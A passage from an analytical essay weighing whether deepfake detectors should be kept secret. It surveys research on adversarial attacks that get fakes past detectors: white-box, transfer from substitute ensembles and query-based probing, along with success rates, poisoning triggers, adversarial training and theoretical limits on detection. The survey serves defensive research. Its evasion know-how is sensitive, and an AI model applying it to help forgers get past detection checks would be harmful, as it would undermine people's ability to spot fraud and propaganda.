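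Suppose the bank hides the mark and applicants guess 55. Those who score between 50 and 54 raise their scores to 55 and fail. Those who score between 55 and 59 think they have already passed, do nothing, and fail too. If 20 of every 100 applicants score between 50 and 59, the bank wrongly refuses all 20, and the price of opacity is 20 percentage points. Guessing too high also causes mistakes. If applicants think the mark is 65, those who score between 50 and 54 decide it is out of reach and don't try.

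More generally, hiding the rule must increase the bank's mistakes if it changes the outcome for more than twice as many people as the published rule gets wrong. Each changed outcome either creates a mistake or corrects one, and the bank can't correct more mistakes than it was making. Ghalme and colleagues simulated applicants' behaviour using 20,222 real loan requests. Hiding the rule raised the error rate by about 9 percentage points when each applicant had seen only a few earlier decisions, and still by about 4 points when each had seen 4,096.

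This is a good reason for a bank to publish its rule, but it doesn't apply to forgers. The bank loses accuracy because deserving applicants also have to adjust to its rule, and they do so badly when they can't see it. People who film real events don't normally alter their videos to get past a detector. Suppose all genuine videos score at least 60 for realism, all fakes score less, the pass mark is 60, and forgers can add up to 10 points. If the detector's owner publishes the mark, fakes that scored between 50 and 59 get through. If the owner hides it and forgers guess 55, those fakes all fail. With 20 such fakes in every 100 videos, the price of opacity is minus 20 points, so secrecy makes the detector more accurate. The bank solved its problem by publishing a higher mark, but the detector's owner can't do the same, because genuine videos that scored between 60 and 69 would then fail.

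The loan result might still apply where honest people adapt to a detector. A student who wrote an essay unaided might rephrase it to avoid being falsely accused of using AI, and would do that better if the detector were public.

A later paper, *Should Decision-Makers Reveal Classifiers in Online Strategic Classification?* (Shao, Xie and Yang, 2025), assumes instead that people can't see the current rule and respond to a weighted average of earlier ones, much as a forger might practise on old detectors. Hiding the current rule can then multiply the owner's mistakes in the worst case, by around ten if each rule counts for 90% as much as the one that followed it. But the model also assumes that the owner learns the truth after every decision, whereas the owner of a detector may never find out which of the videos that passed were fake.

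*Ambiguous Strategic Classification* (Hikri and Rosenfeld, 2026), which shares an author with the loan study, finds that the best policy is generally neither full disclosure nor full secrecy. An employer might announce that an interview will cover one of two subjects without saying which, so that applicants have to prepare for both. Similarly, the owner of several detectors could publish them all and keep secret which one is in use. The result depends on people being cautious and making an effort only if it guarantees success, but a forger who loses little when a fake fails may take the chance.

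### How long a secret should last

Leibowicz and colleagues claim that fraud control often relies on a period of obscurity. This is probably the strongest reply to Kerckhoffs, but they give no examples and don't say how long such a period lasts. Ghalme and colleagues describe volunteers in Germany who collected people's data to work out how SCHUFA, a secret credit-scoring system, reached its results. Forgers can learn from a detector's verdicts in a similar way, so the detector's owner should expect the method to become known over time.

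Under what Hall and colleagues call coordinated disclosure, a computer security researcher reports a fault privately, gives the company time to fix it, and then publishes. The two sides of the debate over publishing are therefore closer than they appear, since both accept a delay. But a software company uses the delay to remove the fault, while a detector relies on a fault in the generator, which its owner hopes will remain. Publishing after the delay may still prompt forgers to fix that fault, so a fixed delay of a few months has no special merit for detectors.

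It would make more sense for a detector's owner to publish its method once forgers have largely moved on to generators the detector can't catch. By then the owner has little left to protect, and other researchers can still learn from the method. The main risk is that the owner's newer detectors share the old one's blind spots, in which case publishing would help forgers beat them too.

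## How much a forger gains from knowing the detector

Supporters of secrecy think a forger gains a great deal from having a detector, while supporters of publication think a capable forger does nearly as well without it. Experiments can help settle this disagreement. Researchers slightly alter fakes that a detector catches, to try to get them past it, and compare attackers who had the detector's weights with attackers who didn't. The altered fakes are called adversarial examples, and the share that gets through is the attack's success rate.

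In *What Makes Adversarial Examples Transfer Across Deepfake Detectors?*, Mamede, Neto and Sequeira (2026) compared attacks made with and without access to a detector's weights, using 60 detectors of fake face images. An attacker with the weights got more than 99.7% of fakes past the detector on average. An attacker without them can make fakes that fool a substitute detector and hope they also fool the target. With a single substitute picked at random, the average success rate was only 7% for one attack method and 20% for another. But 96% of fakes got past the target in at least one of the versions made on the other 59 detectors.

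Suppose a detector would catch 1,000 unaltered fakes. A forger with its weights gets about 998 through. A forger with one random substitute detector gets 72 or 195 through, and one who can try every version gets 964 through. So the value of secrecy depends heavily on how many detectors a forger can practise on and how many attempts the owner allows.

### An attacker who has the weights

Detectors have almost no defence against someone who has their weights. Eddoubi, Ricker and colleagues (*RAID*, 2025) attacked seven detectors of AI-generated images and measured their AUC, a score on which 0.5 is no better than guessing. The AUC fell to 0.00 for five detectors and to 0.03 and 0.05 for the other two. The detectors ranked nearly every pair of real and fake images in the wrong order because the researchers had altered real images to look fake as well as fakes to look real.

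*Deepfake detectors are DUMB* (Serrano, Umlil and Thomas, 2026) tested three attack methods on five face detectors. When the attacker had the detector's weights, the average success rate was 86%, and the strongest method succeeded 99.6% of the time.

Older detectors were just as weak. Carlini and Farid (2020), in *Evading Deepfake-Image Detectors with White- and Black-Box Attacks*, used the weights of one well-known detector to reduce its AUC from 0.95 to 0.0005. In January 2021, Shehzeen Hussain and colleagues presented an attack on video detectors that succeeded more than 99% of the time when the attacker had full access to the detector, according to UC San Diego's *Deepfake Detectors can be Defeated, Computer Scientists Show for the First Time*. If a detector's weights leak, its owner should therefore assume that it no longer works against anyone skilled who has them.

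### An attacker who knows the design

Mamede and colleagues' results show roughly how much a forger gains from knowing a detector's design but not its weights, because some of their substitutes shared features with the target. With one attack method, using a substitute with the same base network as the target raised the success rate by 22 percentage points. With the other method, two other features mattered more than the base network. Sharing the target's pretraining (the general training a network gets before it learns to spot fakes) added 21 points, and training on the same fakes added 19.

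A forger who learns these details from a paper can pick a much better substitute for the detector, but the substitute is still far less useful than the detector itself. With the first method, attacks using substitutes that shared the target's base network succeeded between 21% and 32% of the time on average. A laboratory that publishes its paper but not its weights therefore withholds what would help a forger more, at least if the forger gets only one try.

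Some detectors have no private weights to withhold, because they need no training and rely on an image-generator component that is usually free to download. The component compresses an image and rebuilds it. It rebuilds the generator's own images more accurately than it rebuilds photographs, so an image is probably fake if the rebuilt copy is very close to the original. Demchenko, Ricker and Fischer (2026) studied three such detectors in *Training-Free Reconstruction-Based AI-Generated Image Detectors Are Inherently Vulnerable to Adversarial Examples*.

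Once a forger knows this principle, keeping the detector's other details secret offers little protection. In a test with 300 fakes and 100 real photographs, small alterations to the fakes lowered the AUC of all three detectors to 0.5 or below, which is no better than chance. The researchers didn't tailor the alterations to any one detector, and they expect future detectors based on the same principle to share the weakness. A forger whose generator is private might do less well, because they would not have the exact component to practice on. One detector also recovered somewhat when the researchers switched on a second test, which worked better on more heavily altered fakes.

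### An attacker who sees only the answers

In the experiment by Hussain and colleagues, an attacker who could only submit videos and read the detector's probability for each frame succeeded 86% of the time, about 13 percentage points less than an attacker with full access to the detector.

Mavali, Ricker and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness of AI-Generated Image Detectors in the Real World*, found a much weaker effect when they allowed the attacker at most 500 queries. The average AUC of four image detectors fell from 0.88 to 0.74 according to the paper's results table, or to 0.65 according to its text. One detector did no worse than before. The researchers attributed the weak effect to the query limit and to how they chose the queries. The two experiments also differ in that one used video and the other still images, but both are consistent with Neekhara's advice to limit queries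 and hide the scores.

The detector's answers also help an attacker who has substitutes. The 96% success rate in the experiment by Mamede and colleagues holds only if the attacker can find the version of each fake that works, and the researchers call it an upper bound. Each fake had 118 versions, made with 59 substitutes and two attack methods, so an attacker might have to submit all 118. A cap on queries is meant to prevent this kind of trial and error.

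### An attacker who starts with nothing

Detectors often share weaknesses, so a fake built to fool one can also fool another, which researchers call transfer. A forger can therefore practise on public detectors without access to the one they want to fool.

Fakes built to fool a single substitute detector do not reliably fool others. Eddoubi and colleagues found that fakes built to fool detectors based on CLIP, a large public image model, also severely degraded other CLIP-based detectors but barely affected two detectors built on an older kind of network. Whichever substitute they used, at least one other detector was almost unaffected.

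Fakes built to fool several substitute detectors at once are much more effective than those built to fool one. When the researchers built fakes against six of their seven detectors and tested them on the seventh, its AUC fell to between 0.02 and 0.36, depending on which detector they left out. Mavali and colleagues did the same with their four detectors, and their strongest method reduced the average AUC to 0.00 (0.02 in the paper's text), compared with 0.49 for attacks built on one substitute. These attacks required no output from the target detector.

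The results were more mixed on nine other detectors that were not used to build the attack. Their AUCs ranged from 0.70 to 0.93 before the attack. Afterwards, seven were still better than guessing, at 0.56 to 0.75, but the other two fell to 0.15 and 0.34. These figures come from alterations twice as large as those in the main tests by Mavali and by Mamede, and Eddoubi and colleagues also tried some four times as large. They don't claim that viewers would fail to notice the alterations.

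To model a forger who can't obtain a close match to the target detector, Mamede and colleagues left out every substitute that shared the target's base network or had trained on all the same fakes. For 64% of fakes, at least one version made with the remaining substitutes got past the target. As before, an attacker would need feedback to find out which version worked.

Commercial services are the most realistic test because their owners keep their detectors private, but researchers have tested them on only small numbers of images. Mavali and colleagues attacked Hive, a widely used service, with 200 images, and its AUC fell from 0.99 to 0.77. At a threshold that would wrongly flag 5% of real images, Hive caught 30% of fakes, down from 99%. Hive confirmed the results. On one of the two image collections, the attack worked mainly by making Hive flag real photographs as fake, which would help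 anyone who wants to discredit genuine evidence.

Eddoubi and colleagues tested 50 fakes on two commercial detectors, Hive and Sightengine. Hive caught 60% of them before the attack and 44% after it, while Sightengine's detection rate fell from 66% to zero. The researchers call these results preliminary, but they show that a forger can evade a detector whose weights are private by practising on other models.

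Some attacks don't depend on the cues that detectors share. In *An Analysis of Recent Advances in Deepfake Image Detection* (2024), Abdullah, Cheruvu and colleagues changed the content of fake images instead of adding noise to them. They did this without access to the detectors and without querying them, and all eight detectors did worse. Detectors built on large general-purpose image models held up better, especially when those models had been trained on more data than the attacker's model. A detector's owner who has more data and computing power than most forgers may therefore have an advantage that doesn't depend on secrecy.

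A forger may not have to fool the detector itself. In *Understanding the Security of Deepfake Detection*, Cao and Gong (2021) found that random noise made a common face-finding program miss the face in at least 80% of images from one collection, which leaves a detector that judges only faces with nothing to judge. They also showed that hidden triggers planted in training data can defeat a detector.

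### The most that secrecy can buy

The table puts the main results together. A higher success rate is better for the forger, and so is a lower AUC.

| Study and measure | With the weights | One substitute | Several substitutes | Answers only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mamede and colleagues, success rate | over 99.7% | 7% or 20% | 64% or 96%, counting the best version of each fake | – |
| Serrano and colleagues, success rate | 86% | 69% | – | – |
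| UC San Diego, success rate on uncompressed video | over 99% | – | – | 86% |
| UC San Diego, success rate on compressed video | 85% | – | – | 78% |
| Eddoubi and colleagues, AUC after attack | 0.00 to 0.05 | 0.01 to 0.95 | 0.02 to 0.36 | – |
| Mavali and colleagues, average AUC after attack | – | 0.49 | 0.00 | 0.74 |
| Carlini and Farid, AUC after attack | 0.0005 | 0.22 | – | – |

An owner who hides a detector's weights gains at most the difference between a forger's success rate with the weights and without them. In the experiment by Mamede and colleagues, that difference is 80 to 93 percentage points against a forger with one random substitute detector. It falls to about 35 points against a forger who has many poorly matched substitutes and can find the best version of each fake, and to 3 or 4 points if some of the substitutes match closely.

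Serrano and colleagues found a gap of only 17 points with one substitute. Their five detectors were all trained on the same collection of images, which makes an attack built against one more likely to work on another. They also counted every altered image that a detector got wrong, including any it would have got wrong anyway, whereas Mamede and colleagues counted only fakes that the detector had caught before the attack. The larger gap is probably the better guide for detectors with unusual training data and designs, and the smaller one for detectors that use common public data and designs.

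The AUC results seem to give less support for secrecy. Using a substitute model, Carlini and Farid lowered their target detector's AUC to 0.22, far worse than guessing. Having the weights let them lower it to 0.0005, but the detector already offered no useful protection at 0.22.

The gap will probably shrink as attacks improve, because attackers who have the weights already succeed close to 100% of the time and can hardly do better. Neekhara saw this begin in tests on top entries from Facebook's detection contest. Ordinary attacks on one entry had limited success against the others, partly because each entry located and cropped faces differently. Attacks designed to allow for those differences worked much better against the other entries.

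Most of these attackers relied on detectors that other people had published. If every laboratory withheld its detector, forgers would have less to practise on. Results from Eddoubi and colleagues give some idea of how much that practice matters. Random noise, which takes no practice, lowered the average AUC of their detectors by 10% to 16%, while equally strong attacks built on substitute detectors lowered it by 65% to 87%. A laboratory gains much less if it alone withholds its detector, because forgers can still use everyone else's.

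But a skilled group can train its own substitute for a detector. Carlini and Farid trained theirs on a million images, half of them fakes from the same public generator that the target's developers had used. The substitute made about three times as many errors as the target, but it still worked well enough for them to attack the target. A state could do the same even if every academic kept their detectors secret.

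All of these experiments used images or video, so the gap may be different for voice recordings and text.

### Compression and retraining

Platforms usually compress and resize uploads, which can damage the forger's alterations. In the UC San Diego experiment, compression reduced the success rate from over 99% to 85% for attackers who had the detector's weights, and from 86% to 78% for those who could see only its answers. The gap fell from about 13 points to 7, so keeping the weights secret made less difference after compression.

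Compression does little against the strongest attacks. In the experiment by Mavali and colleagues, the detectors' average AUC under attack was still only 0.02 after processing typical of social media. Much harsher processing raised it to 0.28, still worse than chance (0.5), and reduced the detectors' AUC on unattacked images from 0.88 to 0.67.

Ordinary processing helps against unskilled forgers. Some attacks use a single ready-made alteration that works on almost any image, and Neekhara warned that people with no expertise could share these. In Mavali and colleagues' experiment, such an alteration lowered the average AUC to 0.08, but typical social-media processing raised it to 0.41. This is still below the 0.5 expected from guessing, but the increase suggests that a shared alteration is more fragile than an attack built for one image.

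A detector's owner can also retrain it. *Organic or Diffused* (2024) tested Hive on 105 AI-generated images after a Reddit post described a way to fool it. Over two months, Hive became noticeably harder to fool that way, possibly because the company had retrained it on such examples. Publicity may have helped the defender here, because the company could see the attack too.

Retraining should also help after a theft, because the thief would then have only a substitute for the new detector, though it is less clear how much. The stolen copy would share the new detector's base network, pretraining and much of its data, and Mamede and colleagues found that attacks transferred most easily between detectors that shared these features. They trained each detector only once, so they couldn't measure how well an attack on one version works against a freshly trained version of the same design.

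### Training detectors on attacked fakes

The usual defence is adversarial training, in which developers add correctly labelled altered images to the training data so that the detector learns to recognise them. Serrano and colleagues retrained their five detectors from scratch in this way, with altered images making up a fifth of the data. When the altered images came from all three attack methods and all five detectors, the average success rate fell from 86% to 5% for attacks built on the same design, and from 69% to 6% for attacks built on a different one. Performance on ordinary images dropped slightly, from an average AUC of 0.954 to 0.943.

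The detectors mainly learned to resist attacks they had seen. When the researchers trained them on two attack methods and tested them on the third, between 30% and 40% of attacks succeeded. Retraining did not lower success rates on a second image collection, which the detectors had not trained on. The rates there were 53% and 56% before retraining and 57% after. Training on one of the weaker attack methods alone raised the success rate against the same design to 66%.

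The researchers built all their test attacks using the original detectors, before the retraining. Their results therefore suggest that retraining can protect a detector whose old weights have leaked, if its owner keeps the new weights private. The results don't show that the retrained detector could resist someone who has its new weights.

Mavali and colleagues tried the same defence with less training. They replaced the large image model inside one detector with a version that other researchers had already trained to resist attacks, so they only had to train the detector's last step. They built two protected detectors this way, one with stronger protection than the other. Under the strongest attack, the original detector's AUC was 0.00, while the protected detectors scored 0.61 and 0.72 according to the results table, or 0.69 and 0.76 according to the text.

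This protection reduced accuracy more. On unattacked images, the AUC fell from 0.91 to 0.88 for the lighter version and 0.84 for the heavier one. With the threshold set to wrongly flag 5% of real images, the heavier version caught 54% of ordinary fakes, while the original had caught 66%. Under the strongest attack, the heavier version caught 30% and the original caught none. An owner who expects few skilled attackers might reasonably prefer the original.

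Abdullah and colleagues also found that adversarial training helped, but described it as a "temporary measure". Forgers can respond with an attack that the detector was not trained on.

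## Whether detectors fail even when nobody has revealed them

Many forgers get past a detector without attacking it. They download a popular new generator, and the detector misses its output because the detector's developer had no examples of it to train on. If this happens often, a detector soon loses its value even if it is kept secret.

Generalization is a detector's ability to catch fakes from unfamiliar generators. In *The Tug-of-War Between Deepfake Generation and Detection*, Lee, Lee and colleagues (2024) explain that this is difficult partly because developers train detectors on fakes, so a generator has to exist before anyone can train a detector on its output. Leibowicz and colleagues illustrate the problem with their imaginary Twitter and its 15 private detectors. A researcher releases a generator that inserts people into crowds without swapping any faces, and Twitter's detectors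 miss these fakes. Twitter adds a sixteenth detector for them but still misses one in three.

### Facebook's contest

Facebook's detection contest of 2019 and 2020 gave an early measure of the problem. More than 2,000 participants trained detectors on face swaps that Facebook had made with paid actors. Facebook ranked the entries on a public leaderboard using similar videos, and awarded the prizes based on a hidden test of 10,000 clips.

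In Meta's Deepfake Detection Challenge, the entry that led the public leaderboard was right about 83% of the time on the public test but only 57% on the hidden test, where it came 905th, according to Leibowicz and colleagues. The eventual winner fell from 82% to 65%. Random guessing would have scored 50%. No entry reached 70% on the hidden test, and the other four prizewinners had ranked between 6th and 37th on the public leaderboard, according to Meta's *Deepfake Detection Challenge Results* (2020).

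*The DeepFake Detection Challenge (DFDC) Dataset* explains that half of the hidden clips came from the internet and half were new clips that Facebook made. Facebook altered about 79% of its own clips with effects such as blur, overlaid text and face filters, partly to imitate people trying to fool detectors. Leibowicz and colleagues describe the hidden clips as data from real users, which nobody had made to evade detectors, but that is true only of the half from the internet.

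Those alterations don't explain the poor results, because the detectors did well on Facebook's half. The contest scored entries by log loss, which penalises confident wrong answers, so lower is better. A program that gives every video a score of 0.5 gets 0.69. The five winners had learned to recognise Facebook's fakes, scoring between 0.17 and 0.22 on its clips, but they did only about as well as guessing on clips from the internet, where they scored between 0.66 and 0.70.

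Facebook's researchers were more optimistic. The best AUC on the internet clips was 0.734, which they took as evidence that training on their fakes helps detectors catch fakes from the internet. Of the clips the winning detector flagged, 98% were fake when the threshold was so strict that it caught only one internet fake in ten, but only 54% were fake when it caught nine in ten. Such a detector could help an analyst who wants a few strong leads, but not a platform that wants to find most of its fakes.

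### Fakes from social media

*Deepfake-Eval-2024* (Chandra, Lee and colleagues, 2025) tested detectors on material that people had flagged as suspicious during 2024, mostly through TrueMedia.org's checking service. The collection contains 45 hours of video, 56.5 hours of audio and 1,975 images, in 52 languages. People tend to submit items they can't judge themselves, so the collection is probably harder than a random sample of fakes.

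The paper reports that the AUC of nine open-source detectors fell by an average of 50% for video, 48% for audio and 45% for images, compared with their AUC on the data their developers had used to test them. Its results table gives a smaller fall for video, of about 41%. Either way, most of the detectors did little better than guessing.

Australia's national science agency, CSIRO, and South Korea's Sungkyunkwan University also found that none of the 16 leading detectors they assessed could reliably identify real-world deepfakes (CSIRO, 2025). One detector, trained on the faces of celebrities, was much worse at spotting deepfakes of other people. A private detector trained on the same faces would presumably have the same weakness.

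### Why commercial detectors do better

Chandra and colleagues also tested 22 commercial detectors from seven companies. The best were right 78% of the time on video, 89% on audio and 82% on images. They were much more accurate than the open-source detectors, but still below the 90% or more that the researchers would expect from trained human analysts. The audio figure may overstate the commercial detectors' accuracy, because when a recording's source didn't show whether it was real, the researchers labelled it fake only if it sounded wrong and at least two commercial detectors had flagged it.

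Secrecy probably explains little of this lead. It gives a private detector an advantage over a public one when forgers adjust their fakes to beat the public one, but most people who post fakes on social media probably don't do that. Newer training data is a likelier explanation. To measure how much it could help, the researchers retrained the nine open-source detectors on 60% of their collection, without changing the detectors' designs, and tested them on the other 40%.

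| Detector | Material | AUC on its original test data | AUC on the 2024 collection | AUC after retraining |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GenConViT | Video | 0.96 | 0.63 | 0.82 |
| FTCN | Video | 0.87 | 0.50 | 0.71 |
| Styleflow | Video | 0.95 | 0.51 | 0.56 |
| AASIST | Audio | 1.00 | 0.43 | 0.91 |
| RawNet2 | Audio | 0.99 | 0.53 | 0.88 |
| P3 | Audio | 1.00 | 0.58 | 0.92 |
| UFD | Images | 0.94 | 0.56 | 0.56 |
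| DistilDIRE | Images | 0.99 | 0.52 | 0.56 |
| NPR | Images | 0.98 | 0.53 | 0.73 |

The best retrained audio detector nearly matched the best commercial one, with an AUC of 0.92 against 0.93. The best retrained video detector had a higher AUC than the best commercial one, 0.82 against 0.79, but was slightly less accurate. Chandra and colleagues suggest that the companies' advantage may come mainly from how they choose their training data.

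The experiment doesn't prove that, because the retrained detectors had been trained on part of the same collection and could learn its peculiarities, while the companies had seen none of it. It does show that a published design can catch up when its owner has suitable examples.

For images, the best retrained detector was still right only 69% of the time, compared with 82% for the best commercial one. Chandra and colleagues blamed the small number of training images. But *Revisiting Simple Baselines for In-The-Wild Deepfake Detection* (2025) reports 81% on the same collection, using a simple published approach that had scored only 63% in the original study. So the companies' lead on images didn't depend on a secret method either, because outsiders could almost match the best commercial detector by making better use of a public method.

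Retraining on new examples helped most where the detectors had seen nothing similar. Before retraining, two of the video detectors were about 21% less accurate on videos that appeared to come from diffusion models, a newer type of generator, than on other videos. Retraining cut the difference to about 5%. The retrained video detectors still did much worse when only some of the faces in a video were fake, or when the forger had altered something other than a face. The retrained audio detectors were about 7% less accurate on languages other than English, which made up only about a fifth of the collection.

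### The newest generators

*Deepfake Synthesis vs. Detection* (Hasan, Saha and colleagues, 2026) shows that detectors still perform poorly on fakes made with newer methods. It tested ten detectors from 2018 to 2023. On five-second clips, their average AUCs ranged from 0.50 to 0.72, while human viewers scored 0.93.

Those human viewers had an easier task than people face now. For *DF26*, Shykula, Yermakov and colleagues (2026) made 2,420 clips of people speaking in public, using seven video generators released between July 2025 and March 2026. Volunteers, mostly students at technical universities, recognised only 52.6% of the fakes. They judged 76% of the real videos correctly, about the same share as in two older collections, so accuracy fell because they missed more of the fakes.

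The researchers also tested nine recent detectors. The detectors' AUCs were between 0.76 and 0.94 on a collection of altered faces, but between 0.44 and 0.70 on the new clips, with six of the nine below 0.57. Results also varied widely by generator. One detector scored 0.93 on clips from one generator and no better than chance on clips from another, so an average score can hide complete failure on a particular generator.

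The detectors faced a different kind of fake as well as new generators, which made the test harder. Their developers had trained all nine on FaceForensics++, a 2019 collection of real videos with altered faces. In the new clips, a generator created the entire scene.

To find out how much the old training data mattered, Shykula and colleagues retrained the best detector from its general-purpose starting point. They used only clips in the style of official statements, with just 71 fakes, all made by Tencent's HunyuanVideo 1.5. They then tested the detector on the other two kinds of clip, casual videos and studio interviews.

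| Generator of the test clips | AUC with the 2019 training data | AUC after retraining on HunyuanVideo |
|---|---|---|
| Grok Imagine 1.0 | 0.67 | 0.97 |
| Veo 3.1 | 0.77 | 0.96 |
| Wan 2.6 | 0.88 | 0.93 |
| Kling 3.0 | 0.71 | 0.70 |

The detector improved greatly on Grok Imagine and Veo, although it had not been trained on clips from either. But the average AUC over all the generators depended on which generator was used for training. It rose from 0.76 to 0.82 after training on HunyuanVideo, barely changed after training on Alibaba's Wan 2.2, and fell to 0.72 after training on Lightricks's LTX 2.3. The researchers had processed the clips from all three in the same way, so these differences make it unlikely that the retrained detector had merely learned to recognize that processing.

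A good score on an old test is therefore weak evidence of how a detector will do next year. *What Do Deepfake Benchmarks Measure?* (2026) notes that scores on standard tests keep rising without a matching improvement on the deepfakes that matter. It cites an analysis that attributes much of the apparent progress to shortcuts in the test data. Keeping a detector secret can make this gap harder to notice if its owner tests it only on familiar fakes.

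### Is there a limit to detection?

New training data can help a detector only if fakes still differ from real material. In *Can AI-Generated Text be Reliably Detected?*, Sadasivan, Kumar and colleagues (2023) proved that there is a limit on how well any detector can perform, and that this limit falls as the difference shrinks. The paper is about text, but the result holds for any kind of material.

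The limit depends on the total variation distance, or TV, between real and synthetic material. Any way of sorting items into two piles puts some share of the synthetic items and some share of the real items in the first pile. TV is the largest gap between those two shares that any sorting can produce. It is 0 if real and synthetic items have the same distribution, and 1 if they never overlap.

A detector is one way of sorting items, so at any threshold its true positive rate can exceed its false positive rate by at most TV. If TV is 0.2 and the detector wrongly flags 1% of real items, it can catch at most 21% of fakes. Adding up the highest possible true positive rate across all false positive rates gives the largest possible area under the curve, which the paper calls AUROC and this account calls AUC:

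AUC ≤ 1/2 + TV − TV²/2

With TV = 0.2, the limit is 0.5 + 0.2 − 0.02 = 0.68.

An example shows where the 0.68 comes from. Suppose 20 of every 100 fakes contain a flaw that no real video has, and 20 of every 100 real videos contain a detail that no generator can produce. The other 80 of each are impossible to tell apart. Pick one fake and one real video at random. The best detector ranks them correctly if the fake has the flaw (20% of the time) or if the fake has no flaw but the real video has the detail (another 16%). In the remaining 64% of cases it has to guess, and it is right half the time, which adds 32%. The total is 20% + 16% + 32%, or 68%.

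Useful detectors need a much larger difference. An AUC of 0.9 requires a TV of at least 0.55. Catching 90% of fakes while wrongly flagging only 1% of real items requires a TV of at least 0.89.

Secrecy can't raise the limit on how well a detector can perform, because that limit depends on how much real and synthetic material differ (their total variation distance), not on who knows about the detector. Publication could lower the limit, but only by leading forgers to make more realistic fakes. A watermark raises it by making synthetic material differ more from real material.

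Sadasivan and colleagues argue that total variation (TV), a measure of how much human and synthetic text differ, will shrink as generators improve. They estimated it for four sizes of GPT-2, an early text generator, and found that larger versions came closer to human writing. But real text has far too many possible passages to measure TV directly, so they sorted words and word fragments into five groups and compared only the patterns of groups. This can hide differences between human and synthetic text but can't create them, so the true TV may be much larger than the estimate and may not fall as the estimate does.

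The bound also works in reverse, so a detector's score gives a minimum value for TV. The detector that Shykula and colleagues retrained scored 0.968 on clips from Grok Imagine, which is possible only if TV was at least about 0.75 in that test. The nine original detectors had scored between 0.14 and 0.67 on the same generator. They failed because they had learned to rely on the wrong features, even though the clips were detectable.

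Fakes that fool people can still contain traces that detectors pick up. Volunteers caught only 25% of the clips that LTX 2.3 made from a starting photograph, roughly the rate at which they mistook real videos for fakes. But three of the detectors trained on old data had AUCs of about 0.80 to 0.84 on those clips, above their averages.

### Judging several items together

Chakraborty, Bedi and colleagues (2023), in *On the Possibilities of AI-Generated Text Detection*, accept the bound but think it is too pessimistic, because it assumes the detector sees only one item. An investigator who suspects a social media account is a bot can examine hundreds of its posts. If the posts all come from the same source, small differences add up. Chakraborty and colleagues prove that the total variation distance (TV) between sets of real and synthetic items approaches 1 as the sets grow, provided the two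 kinds of item differ at all.

If an account in the example with the flawed videos posts either only real videos or only fakes, each extra video gives a detector another chance to find a flaw or a telltale detail. The chance that n videos contain neither is 0.8ⁿ, so the TV for sets of n videos is 1 − 0.8ⁿ. The limit on the AUC rises from 0.68 for one video to 0.80 for two, 0.92 for four and 0.99 for ten.

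An investigator needs more items when no single one is conclusive. Suppose 60% of fakes and 40% of real videos have slightly uneven lighting. TV is again 0.2, but the investigator would need about 20 videos to reach an AUC of 0.9. In such cases the number required grows in proportion to 1/TV², so if a generator halves TV, the investigator needs about four times as many items.

Chakraborty and colleagues also tested the idea on text from GPT-2. A simple detector's AUC rose from 0.73 to 0.97 when it judged two passages from the same source together instead of one. Longer passages also improved detection.

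This reply is convincing for bot accounts and large propaganda campaigns, but less so for a single video of a president announcing a war, since there may be no second video from the same forger. Treating each frame as a separate item helps less than one might expect, because neighbouring frames are nearly identical, and Chakraborty and colleagues show that related items help detection less than independent ones. An account that mixes a few fakes with many genuine posts also violates the assumption that all the items come from one source.

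Existing detectors may not make good use of extra footage. When Hasan and colleagues moved from five-second clips to full-length videos, one detector's average AUC rose from 0.68 to 0.83, but another's fell from 0.62 to 0.46.

### Sharing examples instead of methods

A detector is worth keeping secret only while it works. It may not work for long against new generators, though it can still catch fakes from older tools that people continue to use. Frequent retraining gives the owner more to protect because it makes the current version more accurate, but that accuracy depends on a steady supply of new fakes.

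Examples of new fakes may be more useful to a partner than a detection method. Shykula and colleagues tested nine detector designs trained on old data, and none did well. After training on 71 new fakes, one of those designs did well on several unfamiliar generators. The examples don't have to come from the generator that a partner worries about most, or even from the same country. HunyuanVideo is Chinese, while Grok Imagine and Veo are American.

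Forgers learn nothing new from a clip made with a generator that anyone can download, since they can make such clips themselves, and the clip doesn't show which artifact a detector relies on. But sharing an entire training set carries some risk, because a substitute detector trained on the same fakes as the target is better for forgers to practise on. A laboratory could share some of its fakes and keep the rest for its own detector.

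Fakes collected from the internet are more sensitive, because they show forgers which of their fakes people have noticed. Chandra and colleagues share their collection only with research institutions and people who can show that they work on detection, because they worried that forgers might use it to develop fakes that evade detectors.

Contracts can be a bigger obstacle than secrecy. Shykula and colleagues made their commercial clips through a platform whose terms forbid training other models on them, so researchers may use the clips only to test detectors. Yet these are some of the examples developers most need for training. When the researchers compared two detectors' performance on commercial and open-source generators, the AUCs were 0.22 to 0.23 lower on the commercial ones.

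Partners would also have to keep exchanging examples, since a collection goes out of date as a detector does. They can't tell in advance whether a generator's fakes will improve a detector or, like those from LTX 2.3, make it worse. They would therefore do better to share small samples from many generators than a large collection from one.

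## Why each government treats detection as a security matter

Swapping examples of new fakes works best between partners who both want those fakes caught. The American and Chinese governments both want to catch many of them, such as cloned voices used to defraud pensioners. But each government also has people with reasons to make synthetic media, and each expects the other to use it against them. The main objection to joint work, in both Washington and Beijing, is that a partner helping to build a detector may also be making fakes.

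Suppose the two countries share a detector that catches 90% of fakes. A propaganda unit makes 100 fake videos, runs them through its own copy, and releases only the ten that pass. The detector would still score 90% in a laboratory test but would catch none of the released videos. A second, equally accurate detector that the other country kept private would catch about nine of the ten if its mistakes were independent of the first one's, and none if the two made the same mistakes. Real pairs of detectors fall somewhere in between. With the shared detector's weights, the unit could also alter the 90 rejected videos until nearly all passed, as attackers did with face images in experiments by Mamede and colleagues.

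How much this matters depends on whether each government makes deepfakes and cares whether detectors catch them. Much of the evidence comes from plans, purchase requests and leaked documents, which show what people wanted more reliably than what they did.

### Chinese influence operations

The best-documented Chinese example is the work of Li Bicheng, a researcher who spent a career at military institutes. In *Exploring the Implications of Generative AI for Chinese Military Cyber-Enabled Influence Operations*, Beauchamp-Mustafaga (2024) told a US congressional commission that Li had been designing a system for creating and spreading false content online since at least 2016. In 2019 Li wrote an article with a researcher from Base 311, the Chinese military's only known unit devoted to influence operations. They hoped AI would improve the military's posts, which they said were mechanical and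 ignored differences in age, occupation and personality, so platforms easily identified and deleted them.

Li is now a professor at Huaqiao University and no longer claims a military affiliation, but still receives military funding and writes with military researchers. The 2019 article is good evidence that people close to the Chinese military want to avoid detection. It is weaker evidence about deepfakes, because Li was writing about posts, and platforms often catch fake accounts by how they behave.

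Other Chinese military authors have discussed manipulated video since at least 2011. One article from June 2023 argued that better deepfakes would make offensive operations more covert. But as of February 2024, Beauchamp-Mustafaga had found no direct evidence that the military used generative AI for influence operations. The military might have been slow to adopt it, decided against it, or used it in ways that did not show up in public sources.

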